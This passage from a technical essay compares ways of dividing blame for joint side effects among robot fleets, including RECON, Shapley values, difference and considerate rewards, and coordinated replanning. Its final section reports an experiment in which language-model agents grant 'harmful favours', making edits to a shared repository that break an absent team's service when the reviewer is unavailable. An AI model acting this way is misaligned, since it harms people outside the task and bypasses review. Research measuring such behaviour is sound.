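RECON starts every robot with the same amount, *R*\*, and adds the robot's marginal contribution. The shares add up to *R*, so RECON meets the efficiency condition. Interchangeable robots have the same marginal contribution and get equal shares, so it also meets symmetry. But it violates the null-player condition, because a robot that cannot change anything still has a score of half *R*\*.

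The next table adds an idle robot D at the loading dock to each of the corridor cases.

| Case | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | RECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair: A, B | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Pair with idle D | 6, 6, 0 | 3, 3, 0 | 2.4, 2.4, 1.2 |
| Spare robot: A, B, C | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Spare robot with idle D | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Wide shelf: A, B, C | 6, 0, 0 | 4, 1, 1 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
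| Wide shelf with idle D | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 1, 1, 0 | 2.4, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 |

In the spare-robot case, RECON matches the Shapley value only because of the constant. Both give each robot 2, while marginal contribution gives none of them any blame, so RECON seems to solve the problem of overdetermination. But RECON doesn't distinguish the three robots in the corridor from a robot that was never there, so D gets as much blame as the others once it is on the list. In the wide-shelf case, B and C likewise get no more blame than D, although each helped A to block the corridor.

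More robots make this worse. If the pair case had 23 idle robots, A and B would get 0.44 each and every idle robot would get 0.22. Together, the idle robots would get 5.11 of the 6, or 85% of the blame.

The differences also shrink when the actual penalty is well below the largest possible one. Suppose the penalty for *N* robots in a corridor is again ln(*N* + 1), and 10 of 25 robots are in it. The penalty is then 2.40, compared with 3.26 if all 25 were inside. RECON gives each robot in the corridor 0.098 and each idle robot 0.095, if an idle robot can do no better than stay where it is. An operator could hardly tell from these figures which robots were in the corridor. The Shapley value, by contrast, is 0.240 for each robot in the corridor and 0 for each idle robot.

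A smaller constant would distort the shares less. If the resolver counted the actual state among a robot's options, the marginal contribution could never be negative, so a small constant ε could replace *R*\*. With scores of *D*ᵢ + ε, the shares in the pair case with idle D would be almost exactly 3, 3 and 0. A would get nearly all 6 in the wide-shelf case, and each robot would still get 2 in the spare-robot case. But idle robots would still share the blame in overdetermined cases, because changing one robot at a time can't distinguish them from the others.

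Giving up the null-player condition has one benefit, which is that an agent's blame can fall when it reduces the harm, even where its Shapley value would rise. In the three-route game used in the impossibility proof, this happens when A moves from the corridor to the packing area. A's RECON blame falls from 3 to 2.01, because B is still blamed for 1.29 of the remaining harm even though B's route no longer makes any difference.

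RECON still isn't performance monotone. If the harm in the packing area were 5, the same move would raise A's blame from 3 to 3.24, although the harm would fall. If the other aisle were also shut to A, it would have two routes left, with a blame of 2.21 for the corridor and 2.5 for the packing area. A robot that minimized its blame would then choose the corridor, the more harmful route, as it would under the Shapley value.

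### The task first, the penalty second

When the robots replan, they rank policies in lexicographic order instead of subtracting their blame from their task reward. Each robot first compares two policies by how well they do the task, and considers blame only if the policies are equally good or nearly so.

The planning algorithm, lexicographic value iteration, comes from Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*. It first solves the task alone, which gives a value *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each state *s*. It then keeps only the actions that are close enough to the best one:

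(the highest *Q*₁ in state *s*) − *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) ≤ η.

Finally, it solves for the second objective using only the remaining actions. With η = 0, blame can only break ties. A larger η lets the robot do its task slightly worse to reduce its blame.

An operator will usually want to limit the total loss, not the loss at each step. If the robot loses η at every step, the discounted total is

η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ).

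Wray and colleagues therefore set η = (1 − γ)δ, which guarantees that the total loss is at most δ. This setting is cautious because it allows for a loss at every step. Suppose γ is 0.95 and A's only decision is between the corridor and a detour that lowers its task's value by 2. With δ = 2, η is only 0.1, so the planner rejects the detour even though the total loss would be within δ. A would take the detour only if δ were at least 40. Wray and colleagues note that users can relax the bound in practice. An operator who knows that the whole loss occurs at one fork could set η to 2 directly.

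This lexicographic order suits divided penalties because the size of a robot's blame matters only in comparison with the same robot's blame elsewhere. A blame of 0.44 in the corridor and 0 in the other aisle has the same effect as 6 and 0. The idle robots that dilute A's share therefore do less harm to A's new plan than they do to an incident report. If a robot instead subtracted its blame from its reward, a share that was too small would not make it take a worthwhile detour, which was the weakness of average participation. The order also means that nobody has to decide how many late deliveries are worth one blocked corridor. Wray and colleagues consider such weights hard to choose.

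The disadvantage is that the task always comes first, so with no slack, a robot won't take one extra step to avoid a side effect, however large. Rustagi and Saisubramanian acknowledge that some side effects can remain for this reason. An operator could reverse the order, and Wray and colleagues mention safety first and cost second as a natural example. But a robot that put side effects first could avoid them by never leaving the dock, so the operator would then need slack on the side-effect penalty instead.

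Blame and replanning also use different standards for what a robot could have done. A neighbour counts as valid if the system can reach it, even if the robot would have to neglect its task to get there. Suppose A's wide shelf fits only through the corridor. A is sometimes in the corridor without a shelf, on its way to fetch one, so that state is a valid neighbour and A gets the largest share of blame. But A can't deliver its shelf any other way, so replanning will give it the same policy as before.

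Lexicographic planning was already used for side effects caused by a single agent. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein used it with slack, and their agent learned the penalty from various forms of feedback. RECON replaces the learned penalty with a share of the joint penalty.

### From a joint state to a robot's own state

Blame depends on the whole joint state, but each robot plans only over its own states, so RECON copies a robot's blame in a joint state to that robot's own part of the state. If A's blame in a joint state is 3, then A's part of it, such as "in the corridor with a shelf", gets a penalty of 3 in A's model.

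The same local state can belong to many joint states. In the pair case, A's blame for being in the corridor is 3 when B is there too and 0 when B isn't. Both can happen, because robots in the simulations sometimes slip into a neighbouring cell and arrive late. The formula then gives two penalties for one local state, and the program has to reduce them to one, for example by taking the average or the larger. No single value is right in both situations, because a penalty based only on A's state can't reflect a harm that depends on both robots.

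The copied penalties also cover only what the robots did under their original policies. Suppose a second, equally fast narrow corridor runs parallel to the first. It carries no penalty because nobody used it before, so A and B both move there and block it instead. Running RECON again would penalize the second corridor and could send both robots back to the first. Rustagi and Saisubramanian say that repeating the method takes a lot of computation and may not improve the policies each time.

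The paper's remedy is to train a model that predicts a robot's penalty from a few features of its own state. In the warehouse, these are the size of the shelf, its stage of processing and whether the robot is in a corridor. The training data are the blame values from the original policies. One version also includes the counterfactual neighbours, which give the model examples of states that never occurred.

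This solves the problem of the second corridor. The model has no feature for which corridor a robot is in, so a high penalty for carrying a shelf through one corridor applies to every corridor. A and B would then avoid both corridors if they could do so without doing worse at their tasks.

But A still can't use the model to find out whether B is in the corridor, because B isn't among the features. If the model is trained to minimize squared error, as many are, it will predict roughly the average blame over its training cases. For example, if B is there half the time, the prediction for A is 1.5. A then avoids the corridor even when it is empty, which does no harm if the other aisle is just as fast. With slack, the same prediction could cause pointless detours.

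The model can also assign blame to idle robots. D's state at the dock gets a penalty of 1.2 whenever A and B block the corridor. If D's task lets it wait elsewhere, the copied penalty gives it a reason to move to any place that has no penalty. The learned model reduces this problem if its training data also include many examples of idle robots when no harm occurred.

### The simulations

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three grid worlds. In the first, underwater robots collect chemical samples on a 20 × 20 grid. The robots are modelled on salps, marine animals that can form chains. The samples leave residues, and several robots carrying them close to coral may damage it. The second world is based on the cooking game Overcooked. A fifth of the agents clean a kitchen and the others make soup, and food quality drops if ingredients come near the garbage bins. The third is the warehouse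 with narrow corridors. Each world has five versions, which differ in where the coral, bins or corridors are. In all three worlds, a robot receives 100 for completing its task and loses 1 per step, and a move succeeds 80% of the time.

If both constants in the logarithmic penalty are 1, a single robot causes a penalty of ln 2 = 0.69, a second adds 0.41 and a third adds 0.29. As printed, the formula penalizes a lone robot, although the problem description says that robots do no harm in isolation. The program may apply the formula only when several robots are present. If it doesn't, the first robot always adds the most, and the simulations contain no side effects like the pair case, where the harm appears only with the second robot.

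With half of the robots replanning, both learned versions of RECON had lower penalties than the other methods in all three worlds. Adding the counterfactual neighbours to the training data improved the results in only a few cases, so most of the benefit came from the learned model itself. Five versions of each world are a small sample, and they differ little except in layout.

The run times grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots. With 100 robots, they were as follows:

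| World | RECON | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater samples | 4.0 min | 2.9 min |
| Kitchen | 205.1 min | 174.4 min |
| Warehouse | 12.4 min | 10.0 min |

RECON took 18% to 38% longer because it compares all the valid neighbours. This increase is modest for a calculation that takes place before the robots start work. The large differences between the worlds suggest that the size of each robot's planning problem matters more than the method of dividing blame.

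### The two rival signals

The comparison with the difference reward depends on a formula that looks wrong. As printed, the baseline's blame is

*R* − (the highest penalty among the robot's valid neighbours).

Subtracting the highest penalty leaves an agent with less blame than subtracting a lower one, although the paper says that using the highest penalty assigns blame aggressively and so produces safer behaviour. If A blocks the corridor and one of its neighbours is just as harmful, perhaps because A could carry a different shelf there, then A's blame is 6 − 6 = 0. Subtracting the lowest penalty would give 6.

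The choice of default matters here, unlike in the incentive proof, because the penalties cover only states that occurred. If A's blame in the blocked corridor is 0, A has no reason to switch to the unvisited aisle, which has no penalty either. If its blame in the corridor were 6, A would have a reason to switch.

The other rival is the considerate reward, which comes from Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*. In their setting, one agent learns while all others have fixed policies and act only after it has finished. The learning agent's reward is

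α₁ × (its own reward) + α₂ × (the value of the final state to those who come next),

where the second term, discounted by one step, applies only when the agent finishes. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to itself and to others. The value to others can be an expected value or the worst case. A third version counts only losses compared with the initial state, so that the agent gets no extra reward for improving things.

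Experiments tested the considerate reward in a simulated kitchen. In one scenario, an agent that ignored the others took its salad ingredients and left the fridge open, which ruined the food for the next agent. With the considerate reward, the agent avoided this side effect. In scenarios where the agents had different abilities, the considerate reward sometimes worked better than a method in which the agent considered only what it could do itself in the future.

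An earlier version by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues (2021) also covers agents that act at the same time. In that case, the learning agent receives a weighted sum of its own reward and everyone else's at every step. If we apply this to the corridor and count the workers among the others, a blockage that lowers the workers' reward by 6 also lowers A's reward by 6 when the workers' coefficient is 1. This is the same as giving every robot the whole joint penalty.

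Rustagi and Saisubramanian's baseline instead scales robot *i*'s reward and the total blame of the other robots, *R* − *B*ᵢ, and adds the two. In the wide-shelf case, *R* − *B*ᵢ is 3 for A and 4.5 each for B and C, so A, the only robot that could clear the corridor by itself, has the smallest term. The sign is also a problem because, if the penalties and the caring coefficient are both positive, a robot gains when the others have more blame.

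Both baseline formulas would make sense if harm were a negative number. The highest value among the neighbours would then be the least harmful, and adding the others' blame would lower the robot's reward. The printed formulas may simply use a different sign convention from RECON, which uses positive penalties. But the paper's discussion of run times says that the difference-reward baseline uses the counterfactual with the maximum penalty, which fits a literal reading of the formulas. Unless the program is checked, RECON's lead over these two baselines is weak evidence that it assigns blame better than a properly computed difference reward.

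### Two robots on a real floor

A further test used two TurtleBots, small wheeled robots that are common in research. They carried boxes of different sizes to their destinations, and some places on the floor were marked with an X. The results give the share of states in which a side effect occurred:

| Method | States with a side effect |
|---|---|
| Naive policy | 40.33% |
| Difference reward | 38.86% |
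| Considerate reward | 46.83% |
| RECON with the learned model | 10.33% |

RECON reduced the side effects by about three quarters. The difference reward had almost no effect, as we would expect if the blame it assigned was close to zero. The considerate reward did worse than ignoring side effects, possibly because it rewarded robots for other robots' blame. But the test used only two robots and one floor plan, so that result could also be an accident of the layout.

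The test shows that the new plans work on physical robots, but it barely tests how to divide a joint penalty. According to Rustagi and Saisubramanian's project page, the penalty arises when either robot or both carry a box over an X. One robot can therefore cause a side effect alone, and a designer could prevent it by penalizing each robot separately for crossing an X with a box. No such separate penalties exist in the pair case. The learned model also works best in cases like this test, where a robot's own state is enough to tell whether it is causing harm.

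### The missing comparison with the Shapley value

The experiments did not include the Shapley value or an earlier approach to joint side effects, which Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues describe in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems using Distributed Coordination*. In a table of related methods, Rustagi and Saisubramanian class both as not scalable.

The table is correct for exact values and an arbitrary penalty. But the general objection doesn't apply to the paper's simulated test worlds, because their penalties depend only on how many robots of each kind are present, so the Shapley value has a simple closed form.

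Estimating Shapley values by sampling would also have been practical. For 100 robots, sampling takes 165,900 evaluations of the penalty formula at the 5% accuracy used before, about a hundred times as many as the 1,701 that RECON needs at most if each robot has 17 neighbours. Both methods repeat the calculation for every joint state they consider. At a million evaluations per second, a thousand joint states take under 2 seconds with RECON and nearly 3 minutes with sampling. The warehouse experiment took 12.4 minutes anyway, but the difference would matter much more if each evaluation required a simulation.

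Natan, Stern and Kalech use Shapley values for a similar problem in *Blame Attribution for Multi-Agent Path Finding Execution Failures*. They study fleets of robots that follow a joint plan without collisions until some of them deviate from it. They divide the blame for the resulting loss of performance among the faulty events, and propose an efficient way to approximate this division.

A fair comparison would need a fleet in which the two methods disagree. In the wide-shelf case, RECON and the Shapley value both rank A first, so updating A alone would give the same result with either. But if the list includes idle robots, the Shapley value ranks B and C above them, while RECON blames B, C and the idle robots equally. An operator who used RECON to choose half of the fleet to update might therefore give new plans to some robots that were waiting at the dock.

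## Choosing which agents should replan

An operator with 25 robots may need to replan for only a few of them to open a blocked corridor. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) rank the agents by blame and update only the highest-ranked ones, because they consider it infeasible to update every agent in a large system.

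The robots plan separately, so updating the whole fleet instead of half of it should at most double the time spent on replanning. The stronger reasons to update fewer robots probably concern what happens afterwards. Choudhury and colleagues point out that redesigning an agent's reward may mean suspending operations and testing extensively. New plans can also make deliveries later, and some of the robots may belong to owners who have to agree to the change.

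### RECON's test of the ranking

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the ranking with 25 agents in each of their three simulated worlds. They updated between 10% and 100% of the agents, starting with those with the most blame. RECON reduced the side effects without giving most of the fleet new policies. Based on this trend, they updated half of the agents in their other simulations.

In some cases, harm remained even when all 25 agents replanned. Rustagi and Saisubramanian attribute this to the priority of the task, which they call a characteristic of the problem and not a limitation of RECON. That is true for a robot with a single fastest route, but harm can also remain because each robot replans without knowing the others' new routes, which is a limitation of the method.

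The experiments compared methods that calculate the penalties differently, but none that chose agents at random, so the results don't show how much the ranking itself contributes. Giving the same penalties to a random half of the fleet might have worked nearly as well, especially where many robots had similar blame.

The choice among equally blamed robots can also matter a lot. Suppose that two corridors each contain five robots, and that *N* robots in a corridor cause a penalty of ln(*N* + 1), which levels off as in the simulations. The total penalty is 2 × ln(6) = 3.58. By symmetry all ten robots have the same blame, so ranking them by blame doesn't help the operator choose which five to update. If the operator updates all five robots in one corridor and they leave, the penalty falls by 1.79, or 50%. If the operator instead updates three robots from one corridor and two from the other,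 and those five leave, it falls by only 1.10, or 31%.

### A share of past harm is not removable harm

A case with five robots shows how far the ranking can mislead. Any two of A, B and D are enough to block one corridor, for a penalty of 12. C and E together block another, for a penalty of 6. With all five present, the total penalty is 18. The corridors are separate, so by additivity we can divide each penalty separately. The first is a larger version of the spare-robot case, so A, B and D each have a Shapley value of 4. The second is the pair case, so C and E each have a value of 3.

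An operator who can update only one robot would therefore pick A, B or D. But if A leaves, B and D still block the first corridor, so the harm stays at 18. If C leaves instead, the second corridor opens and the harm falls by 6.

When two robots can replan, the ranking picks A and B, which together reduce harm by 12, the most that any pair can. A greedy choice, which adds whichever robot reduces harm the most at each step, reduces it by only 6, because it starts with C and no second robot then reduces harm further.

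RECON has a different flaw. It adds the same constant to every robot's marginal contribution before rescaling, so it still ranks the robots by marginal contribution. If the largest possible penalty is 18, C and E get 4.24 each, while A, B and D get 3.18 each. With two updates, RECON would pick C and E, although updating C alone would be enough to open their corridor.

The table shows how much harm each method removes if the robots it chooses leave their corridors. Ties go to the robot whose letter comes first.

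| Robots updated | Shapley ranking | RECON ranking | Greedy choice | Best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 0 | C: 6 | C: 6 | C: 6 |
| 2 | A, B: 12 | C, E: 6 | C, A: 6 | A, B: 12 |
| 3 | A, B, D: 12 | C, E, A: 6 | C, A, B: 18 | A, B, C: 18 |
| 4 | A, B, D, C: 18 | C, E, A, B: 18 | C, A, B, D: 18 | A, B, C, D: 18 |

Blame divides the harm that occurred, whereas the operator needs to know how much harm a change would remove. For a set of robots *S*, that is the removable harm *D*(*S*). If *c*(*S*) is the cost of replanning those robots, including testing and late deliveries, the operator should choose the *S* that maximizes

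*D*(*S*) − *c*(*S*),

subject to any limit on the number of updates. If each update costs 2, for example, C alone is worth 6 − 2 = 4, A and B together are worth 12 − 4 = 8, and A, B and C are worth 18 − 6 = 12. Updating all five is worth only 8, because the last two updates remove nothing. If each update costs more than 6, it's better to leave both corridors blocked.

Finding the best set can take a lot of computation. A fleet of 25 has 300 pairs and 2,300 groups of three, which a monitor can check one by one if each evaluation is fast, but it has 5,200,300 groups of twelve. The search is much smaller when the harm can be split by location. In the five-robot case, the monitor only has to find the fewest robots that open each corridor (two for the first and one for the second), then decide which corridors are worth opening.

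### When the ranking is good enough

If each robot's harm is independent of the others, its blame equals the harm it could remove, and the top-ranked robots are always the best set. If all the robots are interchangeable and in the same place, only the number of updates matters, so any ranking works. The ranking also works in the wide-shelf case, where A alone can clear the corridor and every scheme that distinguishes the robots puts A first.

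The Shapley ranking is also reliable when the harm comes only from pairs. Suppose that each pair of robots adds some fixed penalty, possibly 0, whenever both are present, and that the total harm is the sum of these penalties. Each penalty splits equally between its two robots, so a robot's Shapley value is half the sum of the pair penalties that involve it. A set *S* removes every pair penalty that involves at least one of its members. Therefore

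*D*(*S*) = 2 × (the sum of the Shapley values in *S*) − (the penalties of pairs entirely inside *S*).

The last term is 0 for a single robot, so the robot with the most blame is the one that can remove the most harm. With several robots, the ranking goes wrong only to the extent that the chosen robots form harmful pairs with each other. By a standard result in optimization, the greedy choice here removes at least 63% of the harm that the best set of the same size would.

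The corridor that any two of A, B and D can block isn't of this kind, because all three together cause the same harm as any two. The operator should therefore check for redundancy before relying on a ranking. A simple test is to simulate removing the top-ranked robots together. If the harm hardly falls, the operator needs to consider other sets of robots.

### New plans based on old blame

Blame is calculated from the fleet's old policies, so each change can make it out of date. In the five-robot case, D is harmless once A and B have left, but the original ranking still puts D third. If the monitor recalculates the Shapley values after A leaves, B and D have 6 each and C and E have 3 each. After B also leaves, D has 0, and C and E still have 3 each. The third update then goes to C and removes the remaining 6. Recalculating doesn't help with the first update, which still goes to A.

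When several robots replan at the same time, they can also move the harm somewhere else. For example, A and B may both switch to an equally fast parallel corridor and block that one instead. If only A replans, the harm disappears, so updating half of this fleet is better than updating all of it. An experiment that increases the share of updated agents can miss such a case if it averages its results over many layouts.

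Changing one robot at a time avoids this problem. If the operator accepts a new policy only when it lowers the joint penalty, the process can't return to an earlier set of policies, and it must eventually stop because there are only finitely many deterministic policies. But it needs a new evaluation after every change, and it can stop too early. In the spare-robot case it stops at once, because no robot can lower the penalty alone.

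An intermediate option is to compute new policies for many robots but put only some of them into use. This makes sense if planning is much less of a burden than testing and delays. The monitor simulates different combinations of old and new policies, and *D*(*S*) is then the fall in the penalty when the robots in *S* switch to the policies they would actually use. The simulations also identify robots that would move from one narrow corridor to another. However, the search is limited to the new policies already computed.

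### Blamed robots that cannot change

A robot can have a large share of the blame and no other way to do its task. If A ranks highest but its wide shelf fits only through the corridor, an operator who updates only the top-ranked robot uses the whole budget on A and leaves the corridor blocked.

The removable harm gives the right answer if the monitor counts only changes that the robots can make within their slack, the loss of task value that the operator allows. A then has a removable harm of 0. B and C also have 0 each, because if only one of them changes, the other still blocks the corridor together with A. Their joint removable harm is 6, so the operator should update both, even though they come last in the ranking.

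The planner can identify robots like A before it considers side effects. If a robot has only one action within its slack in each state it can reach, its policy can't change, so the operator can take the robot off the list. If its slack is increased, the robot may go back on the list.

Slack, the loss of task value that agents are allowed, is harder to set for a group than for a single robot. Choudhury and colleagues observe that several agents may be able to avoid harm together that one can't avoid alone, so they don't try to sort side effects into avoidable and unavoidable ones. In their tests, robots gave up much less task value than they were allowed. In one simulation, coordination tended to do better than separate learning only when slack was above 40% of the task's value, although the actual loss was below 5%. A small slack could therefore prevent useful changes even if they would reduce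 the task's value only slightly.

### Replanning together

The alternative to dividing the penalty is to let the robots that cause harm together also plan together. Choudhury and colleagues do this with a method called coordinated lexicographic Q-learning. It requires a network that shows which small groups of robots can cause side effects together, and it assumes that the joint penalty is the sum of these groups' penalties. The method works as follows:

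1. A person approves or rejects sample joint actions, and a program learns from the answers to predict the penalty for other joint actions.
2. Each robot learns by itself how much each action is worth for its own task, and keeps only the actions within its slack.
3. Each group learns a table of the long-run side effects of its joint actions. One member stores the table.
4. At every step, the robots exchange messages to find the combination of permitted actions with the lowest total penalty.

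The last step is a distributed constraint optimization problem, in which each agent controls one choice and the costs depend on combinations of choices. Choudhury and colleagues solve it with an algorithm called Max-Sum, in which robots exchange messages only with others in their groups. Max-Sum finds the best combination exactly on networks without loops, such as those in the paper's tests.

A group's table contains the information that individual penalties leave out, and in both examples the robots can use it to choose their actions without calculating blame. In the pair case, the penalty is 6 if both robots use the corridor and 0 otherwise, so A can use the corridor whenever B is elsewhere. In the spare-robot case, the three robots can find a joint action in which two of them leave.

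Choudhury and colleagues tested the method in two simulated worlds. In one, robots push boxes in separate areas, but neighbours that push boxes over certain surfaces at the same time make a loud noise, which carries a penalty of 10. In the other, robots paint walls, and having more than one robot in a narrow corridor carries a penalty of 5, or 10 if a person is nearby. They compared joint replanning with two ways of learning separately, one that divided each group's penalty equally among its members and one that gave each robot an individual penalty model, which the experimenters assumed was available.

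The comparison with equal division is useful here, because equal division gives the Shapley value when every member of a group is needed for the harm. With six box-pushing robots, joint replanning removed about 60% of the side effects, and equal division removed about 50%. The individual penalty models did worst. The difference of 10 percentage points is modest, but the robots that planned together also gave up less of their tasks. The next table shows the average loss in the box-pushing world when each robot could give up as much as 100% of its task's value:

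| Robots | Joint replanning | Equal division | Individual penalty models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.1% | 6.6% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| 6 | 2.6% | 9.5% | 3.7% |
| 7 | 35.9% | 45.7% | 26.4% |

One likely reason is that equal division gives both members of a pair an incentive to make a detour when one detour would be enough. Joint replanning had its best result with seven robots, where it removed 90% of the side effects, but these robots lost more than a third of their task value on average, and one lost 45%. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't use much slack, which is true for four to six robots but not for seven. The seven robots also worked in larger areas, so the number of robots may not be the cause of their larger losses.

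The size of the groups limits the method. A box-pushing robot in a 5 × 5 area has 50 states (25 cells, with or without a box) and four actions, which makes 200 combinations of state and action. A table for two robots has 40,000 entries, one for three has 8 million, and one for ten has about 10²³. The method can therefore handle a large fleet whose robots interact only in pairs, but not ten robots in one crowded corridor. Rustagi and Saisubramanian object that distributed constraint optimization can become intractable for large problems, and they tested RECON with up to 100 agents, compared with at most seven here.

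People can't label that many joint actions either, because the number grows exponentially with the number of agents. So in a longer version of the paper, Choudhury and colleagues also tried asking only about situations that the robots' existing policies produce. This needs fewer answers, but in the box-pushing world the results fluctuated because the answers didn't generalize well to new situations. Asking about random joint actions in that world worked almost as well as perfect feedback. With five painting robots, both methods eventually halved the side effects.

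Joint replanning also requires the robots to communicate after training, because each robot's choice of action depends on the others' current states. An operator could limit this communication by choosing groups instead of individual robots. In the five-robot case, A, B and D would replan together to remove 12, or C and E to remove 6, and the other group would keep its old policies. Choudhury and colleagues didn't test choosing groups this way, and their method requires someone to identify the groups beforehand.

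### Telling agents which edits did the damage

Agents built on language models can change their behaviour without a new planning calculation if they are told what went wrong. *The Helpful Agent Problem* tested this with pairs of agents working on separate tasks in a shared code repository. One agent needed a change to a file that only the other could edit, and the reviewer who should have handled the request was unavailable. In every task, the obvious change would break an absent team's service, but a safe alternative existed. For example, the agent could add a separate setting for the service that needed the change instead of changing the setting for everyone.

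The repository returned to its original state after each task, so the agents could use the feedback only to act differently next time. "Raw" feedback listed the failed tests, the shared files that had changed, who had changed them, and which files had caused the failures. "Causal" feedback also checked individual items within those files. It restored one item to its earlier state, kept all the other edits, and reported whether the failed test then passed. This check measures the marginal contribution of a single edit, with the original code as the default.

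The experiment also included the penalty on harmful favours mentioned earlier. For each failed test of an absent team, both agents lost 10 points, which amounts to charging each agent the whole joint penalty. Each condition consisted of 20 runs with ten tasks. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Condition | Favours granted in 200 tasks | Harmful favours | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
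| No feedback about harm | 155 | 68 | 43.9% |
| Penalty for both agents | 141 | 34 | 24.1% |
| Raw feedback | 165 | 42 | 25.5% |
| Causal feedback | 174 | 36 | 20.7% |

Causal feedback and the penalty led to almost the same number of harmful favours, but agents with causal feedback granted 33 more favours in total.

The evidence that item-level causes are better than file-level ones is weak. The two conditions differ by only six harmful favours, and all the runs used one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Even if every favour were independent, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Raw feedback also identified the files responsible, so every condition that showed agents the failed tests also identified whose changes had caused them. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of assigning blame from the benefit of learning that something broke.

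Checking one item at a time also fails where marginal contribution does. If two edits each break the same test, restoring either one leaves the test failing, so the check finds no cause. An operator who wants the feedback to cover such cases has to restore several edits together.
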